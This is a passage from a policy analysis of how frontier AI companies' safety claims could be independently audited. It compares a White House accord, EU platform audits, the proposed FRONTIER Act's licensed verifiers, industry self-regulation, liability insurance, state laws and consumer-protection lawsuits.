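| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors, which will check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Companies also have to hire them a month before minimum standards are due, so the auditors may at first have nothing to check the controls against. The board committees may then have to review compliance without an auditor's report.

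The auditors' task is also unclear. In September, it was to assess whether a company's controls worked. In December, a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* described companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could assess the controls by confirming that the company's monitoring software runs and that staff respond to its alerts. Monitoring safety would be much harder, because the auditor would have to find out what the models actually do.

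The accord lets the companies choose their auditors, and Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that it names none. The December deadlines don't cover which records or models the auditors may examine or whether anyone will publish the results, and they don't provide for a second auditor to repeat any of the work. If the reports go only to the board, outsiders may learn that an audit took place but not what it found.

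The accord's main advantage is speed, because the companies can start now, while Congress is still arguing about a law. According to the text, it may later "make sense to codify these steps". But Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies had already taken or promised some of them.

Some auditors want stricter rules, which would also bring them business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), written by a technology auditor, argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones, as they had in Gujarat. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who runs an audit firm, sees a large loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors.

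### Auditors hired by the company

According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, OpenAI wants national rules but would let each developer hire its own auditor. A government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would set the audit method. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, thinks OpenAI's proposal does the least of the main proposals to separate developers from their auditors.

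Letting AI companies choose their auditors makes sense for good practical reasons. An auditor may see model weights that thieves want and research that competitors could copy, so a company needs to trust the auditor's security. OpenAI has stressed that a model's abilities depend on the tools, memory and computing budget it is given. An auditor who already works with the company can probably get this full setup running sooner than a new one. Listed companies hire their own financial auditors for similar reasons.

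The objection is that this creates the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat. Supporters can reply that the law could set the audit method and forbid a company from tying the fee to the result. Those rules would prevent the crudest deals, but an auditor who reports bad news could still lose next year's contract.

### Platform audits in Europe

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. Each company chooses its auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises.

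For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative. The company then has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't, and it must later publish the audit report.

The first reports came out in late 2024, and many gave negative overall opinions. This shows that auditors hired by the companies were willing to report failures, unlike most of those in Gujarat. But a negative opinion is less damaging when many competitors have one too, and a minor breach can be enough to produce one.

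The reports were weaker on the most important duties. The law requires platforms to assess risks to society and take "reasonable" and "effective" measures against them, but it doesn't define those words precisely. Auditors often used benchmarks supplied by the company, so two platforms could pass an audit of the same duty by meeting different standards. Auditing against a company's own benchmarks is close to a conformity check, like the audits of carbon offsets. Some auditors also gave no opinion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, although readers probably wanted to know most about those.

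Europe's system is stronger than the White House accord in one respect, because the Commission can demand data, investigate a platform itself and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, whatever the auditor concludes. ChatGPT was designated under this system in August, so OpenAI will soon have to commission one of these audits too.

### Licensed verifiers

The main federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would create two kinds of outside check. Both apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the spending and revenue thresholds cover the previous 36 months:

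| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Who does it | Any competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Main question | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Does the framework reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
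| How often | Every year | At least every six months |

The compliance audit checks for conformity. The licensed verifier would be more useful because it would have to judge whether the company's framework is good enough.

The company would have to give the verifier unredacted records and access to its staff and systems, and the verifier would have to describe any important limits on its access. The verifier would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not hold back a bad one. The company could redact the public version, but would have to describe and justify each redaction, and officials could check the reasons against the full report. Under its recent terms at Anthropic, METR can also tell readers about important redactions, but those terms depend on Anthropic's agreement.

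Supporters expect competition and the threat of losing a licence to keep verifiers honest. Fathom praises the bill for setting one public standard while letting verifiers improve their methods. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, adds that each verifier would build a track record. It argues that no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being "slow or incompetent", or one that charges more.

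FAI's argument is only partly reassuring. A careful audit can be slow and expensive, and customers in Gujarat preferred cheap audits. An AI developer would still choose its verifier, and each verifier would propose its own tests and methods for the government to approve. The developer could therefore choose the verifier whose approved methods suited it best, as carbon offset developers chose among approved ways to set a baseline.

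The threat of losing a licence works only if the government has a reasonable chance of catching bad work. Suppose a verifier has four clients that each pay $10 million a year. A harsh report has a 50% chance of losing it one client, which costs it $5 million on average. A lenient report costs nothing unless the government finds out and revokes the licence, which would cost the verifier all $40 million. Counting one year's fees, leniency pays unless the chance of being caught is above

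5 ÷ 40 = 12.5%

With 40 clients instead of four, the verifier would have $400 million to lose, and the figure would be only 1.25%. The bill requires verification only for the largest developers, so most verifiers would probably have few clients and depend heavily on each one.

The bill does give officials ways to catch poor work. They could order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This could work like Gujarat's back-checks, but the bill does not require officials to choose cases at random or use a different verifier. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But disasters are rare, so a lenient verifier might work for years before one exposed its leniency.

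The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But the immunity also removes a penalty that would encourage careful work.

Anthropic's proposal, published in June 2026, is closer to Gujarat's solution. According to Fathom, Anthropic wrote that "self-assessment is not enough" and called for licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against companies shopping for lenient evaluators. With a shared fund, an evaluator would not depend on any one company for its fee, but the fund would help less if a company could still choose its evaluator. Anthropic would also let the government block or deter the release of a model that evaluators found unacceptably risky.

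A company could object that an assigned evaluator would lack the right skills or need months to learn its systems. In response, regulators could assign evaluators for several years and let a company reject one for a stated conflict of interest or security problem, though an unlimited right to reject evaluators would give the choice back to the company.

### A standards body funded by the industry

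Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body modelled on American financial self-regulation. Under that system, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, writes rules for stockbroking firms, examines the firms and can fine or expel them. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and their fees pay for most of its work.

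Under a FINRA-style system, a company could not pick a lenient examiner, because the examiner would work for the standards body. The body could also hire experts at industry salaries and update its rules faster than Congress can pass laws. Fathom quotes Owen Larter, a policy executive at Google DeepMind, making a similar case in June for a "fluid, dynamic, standards-based approach".

The industry as a whole would still pay, however. A body that depends on a handful of companies might write rules that suit them all, or rules that keep out smaller competitors. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it depends much less on any one of them than an AI body would. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, also supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. An AI body would need a similar supervisor, with enough technical staff to notice when the rules were too weak.

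### Insurers with money at risk

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, argues that licensed verifiers could still have a financial reason to please developers. It proposes that the law instead require developers to buy liability insurance. Unlike a verifier, an insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay for the damage even if nobody proves that it was careless, so it has a direct reason to inspect carefully, charge dangerous companies more and refuse the worst.

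This works best for losses that the insurer can afford. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected cost is only

$1 billion ÷ 1,000 = $1 million

Removing the risk would therefore be worth $100 million a year to society but only $1 million to the insurer, so the insurer would have little reason to pay for a thorough inspection.

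A law could require AI companies to carry more insurance or to share the largest losses. American law does both for nuclear power plants. Each site must have private insurance, and all operators must contribute to a shared pool after a severe accident. AI insurers would still have little data to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. They would also care mainly about harm for which a court would make the developer pay, and they might keep what they learned to themselves.

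### Which proposals are law

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers about audits of catastrophic risk. Meanwhile, several states have passed their own laws:

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Requires compliance audits and licensed verifiers | Introduced on 23 July 2026 and sent to two House committees |
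| Illinois SB 315 | Requires outside audits of frontier developers every year | Law |
| California SB 813 | Sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations | Signed on 9 September 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered ones from covered audits | Signed on 9 September 2026 |
| Connecticut pilot | Allows the state to approve up to five verification organisations | Law since spring 2026 |
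| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of how to license verifiers | Law since April 2026 |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the source for the federal bill's status. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. If the federal bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

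Illinois has gone furthest by making audits compulsory, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains. California's two laws deal with the auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the laws cover assessments of the controls and systems a company needs to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both bills, while a software trade group warned that California was setting its own rules before national and international standards were ready. The companies in the White House accord are due to hire their auditors two years before California's register has to open.

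In Connecticut, a certificate from an approved organisation would help a company in court but would not shield it completely. A certificate granted too easily could therefore leave the public worse off than no certificate. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

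### What an auditor could conclude

Two companies can both say that they passed an independent audit when one auditor spent a week reading documents and the other spent months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, so that readers could tell how much an audit had established. In outline:

| Level | Access and work | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
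|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An audit of particular systems over a limited period, with some non-public information | Specific claims hold up, if the company's information is honest | Yes, this is about the best current practice |
| 2 | Deeper access to systems, records, staff and the way the company is run | Claims about the company's practices hold up too, with less reliance on its word | A realistic near-term goal |
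| 3 | Broader and longer access, with more independent checking | Serious hidden problems are unlikely | Not yet |
| 4 | Continuous verification that is designed to withstand deception | The claims hold even if the company tries to cheat, which could support a treaty between countries | Not yet, as it needs new technical methods |

Suppose a company announces that its model completed 18% of a set of dangerous tasks, below the company's limit of 20%. A Level 1 auditor could check the test records and perhaps rerun the tasks. A Level 2 auditor could also ask staff whether they had run the test several times, and read the discussions in which they chose the limit. An auditor would need something close to Level 4 to rule out a second, more dangerous model that the company had hidden from outsiders.

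The White House accord does not specify an audit level, so a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor for a brief Level 1 audit or something less.

Companies had made few firm promises of their own before the accord. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and few of the frameworks committed the company to a substantial outside audit. The study scored only what companies had written down, so a company that used outside testers without promising to do so could score lower than its practice warranted, though it could also drop that practice without breaking a promise.

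Giving auditors more access can't make up for a poor test. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* says that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. By the time a six-month audit is finished, the company may have already replaced the model.

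### Penalties for false safety claims

A company has less reason to exaggerate if it may have to defend its claims in court. American consumer-protection laws prohibit businesses from misleading their customers, and states have begun to apply these laws to statements about AI safety.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI (Common Dreams, *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, 2026). They accuse the company of harming children and deceiving adults in a reckless pursuit of profit (Phillips, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). California sued separately in November, also accusing the company of deceptive safety claims (Scripps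 News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). No court has yet tested these allegations.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The FTC was seeking information and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

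If the state cases go ahead, the courts could order OpenAI to hand over internal messages and make its staff testify under oath, which no voluntary audit can do. Lawyers could then compare what OpenAI told the public with what its employees knew at the time. But many lawsuits end in a settlement, and the evidence may then stay private.

Consumer-protection law works better against precise claims than vague ones. A court can check whether a company ran a particular test on a particular model, as it claimed, but "we take safety seriously" is hard to prove false. A company that fears lawsuits may therefore publish fewer figures, which would leave outsiders with less to verify.

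The FRONTIER Act would try to prevent this by requiring developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results when they release a new model. It would also forbid them to knowingly make an inaccurate statement in those reports or "convey a false impression", so a company could break the law with a true but carefully selected figure. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation for each day it continues, which adds up to $365 million for a false statement left in place for a year. The bill exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so the government would have to establish what the company knew when it published the figure.
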